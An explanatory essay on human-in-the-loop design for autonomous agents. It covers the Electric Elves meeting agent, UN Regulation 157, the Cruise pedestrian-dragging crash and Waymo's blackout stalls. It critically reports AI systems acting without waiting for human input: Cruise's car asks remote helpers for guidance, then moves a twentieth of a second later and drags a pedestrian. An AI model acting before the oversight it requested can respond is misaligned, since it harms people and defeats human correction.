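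$$\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_U - W(t)]\,dt + \Big(1-\int_0^T P(t)\,dt\Big)\,[Q_F - W(T)]$$

The first part covers the cases where she replies in time, and the second covers those where she doesn't. Friday can also postpone the meeting, which has its own drawback but gives her longer to answer before anyone is left waiting.

An example with invented figures shows when postponing is useful. Suppose a meeting starts in five minutes, the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 1. Waiting loses nothing until the meeting starts. If the user hasn't replied by then, Friday must either decide or postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which it can do only once and which subtracts 1 from the result.

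| Average reply time | Ask, then act at the start | Ask, postpone if there is no reply, then act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 5 minutes | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| 1 hour | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 days | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Postponing helps most when a reply is likely but not immediate, a pattern Scerri and colleagues also found in their own model. They showed that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. In a meeting room, the harm does accelerate. For a small meeting with the user in her office, they estimated the value of acting immediately as 14.8, of asking and then acting as 41.9, and of asking and waiting forever as −277.

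For each meeting, the new version of Friday used a planner that worked out the best action in 2,800 situations, which differed in factors such as the time and the user's location. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting, or tell the other attendees whether the user was coming. The researchers barred it from postponing a meeting more than three times. Users could add their own prohibitions, and some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime.

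Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the postponements on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the planner never repeated the four early failures, and that its remaining mistakes were mostly things like asking a few minutes too soon.

This is encouraging, but the users included the people who built the system. The planner also wasn't always necessary. For deciding when Friday should stop taking offers from possible speakers, three lines of code that asked and then acted did about as well, because reply times and costs hardly varied from week to week.

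Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting, so the agent was changing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. As the researchers increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the planner asked in more situations at first, then in fewer, because the penalty for waiting for a reply had become too high. A designer who increases the penalty for late decisions may therefore get an agent that consults its user less.

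### Ten seconds to take the wheel

A driver who has handed over control is easier to reach than a researcher away from her desk, but the car has much less time to wait for a response. Regulation No. 157 (United Nations, 2020) took effect in January 2021 and sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver does something else. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand".

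The system must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond appropriately to a demand to take over, according to the introduction to the amended regulation, as reproduced by the car industry information service MarkLines. The car must also suspend any activity unrelated to driving on its own screens as soon as the demand begins. This makes the driver more likely to notice the demand, and a household learner could similarly interrupt the film its user is watching.

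Under the regulation as first adopted, the car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. It then turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can take control at any point.

The system has to keep driving safely during those ten seconds. At 60 kilometres an hour, the original top speed for these systems, the car travels about 170 metres while it waits and another 35 while it brakes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists amendments in force since 4 January 2023 that raised the top speed to 130 kilometres an hour and added provisions on lane changes and minimum-risk manoeuvres. At that speed, waiting and braking in the same way would take more than half a kilometre. Designers who want to give a person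 time to answer therefore have to make the system ask while it can still drive safely on its own.

The regulation sets requirements, so it doesn't show how often drivers fail to respond or how well the manoeuvre works on real roads. Stopping in a traffic lane also has risks. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, often had its cars pull over after a collision instead.

### The car that pulled over

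On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. It then sent a request for guidance to Cruise's remote assistance centre. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the taxi started moving again about 0.05 seconds after stopping, without waiting for a reply. It dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull out of the traffic lane. She survived with severe injuries.

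Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software either pulled the car over or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how serious the collision seemed. In this case it misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over.

The car had evidence that should have made it more cautious. About 0.4 seconds before the impact, it detected something in its path that it couldn't identify. It was programmed to treat such an object as a pedestrian, so it braked. But after stopping, it moved off as though nobody could be underneath. Koopman (2024) adds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that one of the side cameras could see the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them.

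Pulling over is usually a good idea, since a car stopped in the road can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen an immediate pull-over because residents and officials had often complained about robotaxis blocking the road. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky thing the car could do.

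Suppose blocking the lane for a minute does 1 unit of harm, and moving with a person under the car does 10,000. Pulling over is better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below about one in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it had assumed was a pedestrian can't be that sure no one is under it, whichever side it thinks the impact was on.

A short wait might have given the remote helpers time to intervene. The car began to pull over 1.83 seconds after the impact, and the helpers were connected to its cameras within five seconds. They saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, but by then the car was already dragging her. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved.

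Cruise instead updated the collision software, and said that with the update the car would have stayed still. It estimated that the old version could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The update corrects a misjudgement Cruise knew about. Waiting for approval would also protect people from misjudgements nobody has found yet, but only if somebody is free to answer.

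### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to cross. They then stay where they are until a helper replies.

Waymo (2026) described the evening to the California Public Utilities Commission. The lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars got stuck at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

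Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Waymo says that some of these had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Neither account includes how long the cars waited for replies.

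The delays affected other people too. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, according to city officials, people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. A fire department official said a firefighter had to deal with a Waymo encroaching on an emergency scene. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that at an earlier meeting with the commission, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

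The staffing figures help explain the backlog. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each reply takes 30 seconds, 70 helpers can answer 140 requests a minute, which is enough for every car to send nearly three an hour if the requests are spread out. But if 700 cars send requests within the same minute, the last one waits five minutes, and it may send another at the next dark traffic light.

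Waymo's system now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic lights rise suddenly, so that they can respond sooner. The company can now also mark a whole region as having no power, and its director of product management told a city hearing that cars there no longer need to contact a helper at dark lights. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. They worked well in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo, but became a hazard when hundreds of cars were affected at the same time.

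The new rule removes a human check, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that check helped. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered Senator Edward Markey's questions about their remote helpers, but none disclosed how often the helpers step in.

### Matching the wait and the default to the situation

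| System | Typical reply time | Time allowed | Who can answer | Default | When the default does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Elves, early version | 5 minutes to 2 days | 5 minutes | The agent's own user | Decide alone | The agent doesn't know what she wants |
| Electric Elves, with planner | 5 minutes to 2 days | Depends on the meeting and where she is | The agent's own user | Often postpone, then decide | Changes disrupt her colleagues' plans |
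| Regulation No. 157 | Not reported | At least 10 seconds | The driver in the car | Stop | Traffic behind is moving fast |
| Cruise | Helpers connected within 5 seconds | About 0.05 seconds | A remote team | Pull over | Someone is under the car |
| Waymo | Usually prompt, slow in the power cut | No limit | About one helper per 43 cars | Stay put | Many cars stop at once |

A time limit is useful only if people can usually reply within it. Cruise's car gave its helpers about a twentieth of a second, so they could only learn what had happened, not reply in time. Waymo's cars instead waited as long as necessary, which was safe for a single car at a junction but not for hundreds in the same part of the city.

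Cruise's default made its car move when it should have stayed still, and Waymo's default had the opposite fault, so a designer can't avoid both failures by always choosing the more cautious-looking action. Defaults would work better if they depended on facts that are hard to get wrong. It is much easier to establish that a car has just hit something than that the impact was on its side, and the collision alone would have been reason enough to stay still. In the power cut, the equivalent fact was that lights were out all over the district, which no car needed to work out for itself at each junction.

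### What this means for a learner's questions about preferences

Some of these lessons apply to the learner with the car. It should know how long its user usually takes to reply at different times of day, because asking at four in the morning with a five-minute limit amounts to not asking. It can also ask the bidder to wait until nine, postponing the decision as Friday did. Its default shouldn't depend on the judgement that is in doubt. Cruise's software chose to pull over because it had misread the collision, and the learner would similarly choose to sell because it had misread the price.

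It is easier to get an answer for a self-driving car than for a value-learning AI, because any trained helper can say whether a junction is clear. Waymo could therefore shorten the queue by hiring more people, but only the user can say what her father's car is worth to her. Mistakes on the road also tend to show up quickly, while a mistake about a user's preference may go unnoticed for months.

Electric Elves comes closest to preference learning, because whether Tambe wanted to give a talk was a question about his preferences. But the planner treated every answer as correct, and its designers had decided in advance how much a late start or a postponed meeting mattered. If the group had stopped caring about punctuality, the planner would have kept moving meetings as before.

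Waymo's repair suggests how a company could handle a currency crash that affects a million households at once. If every learner asked the company's support staff about the dollar, the queue would be far worse than the one in San Francisco. Instead, the company can confirm the crash once and then tell every learner to stop selling. Each learner still has to ask its own user for a new price when she wakes up.
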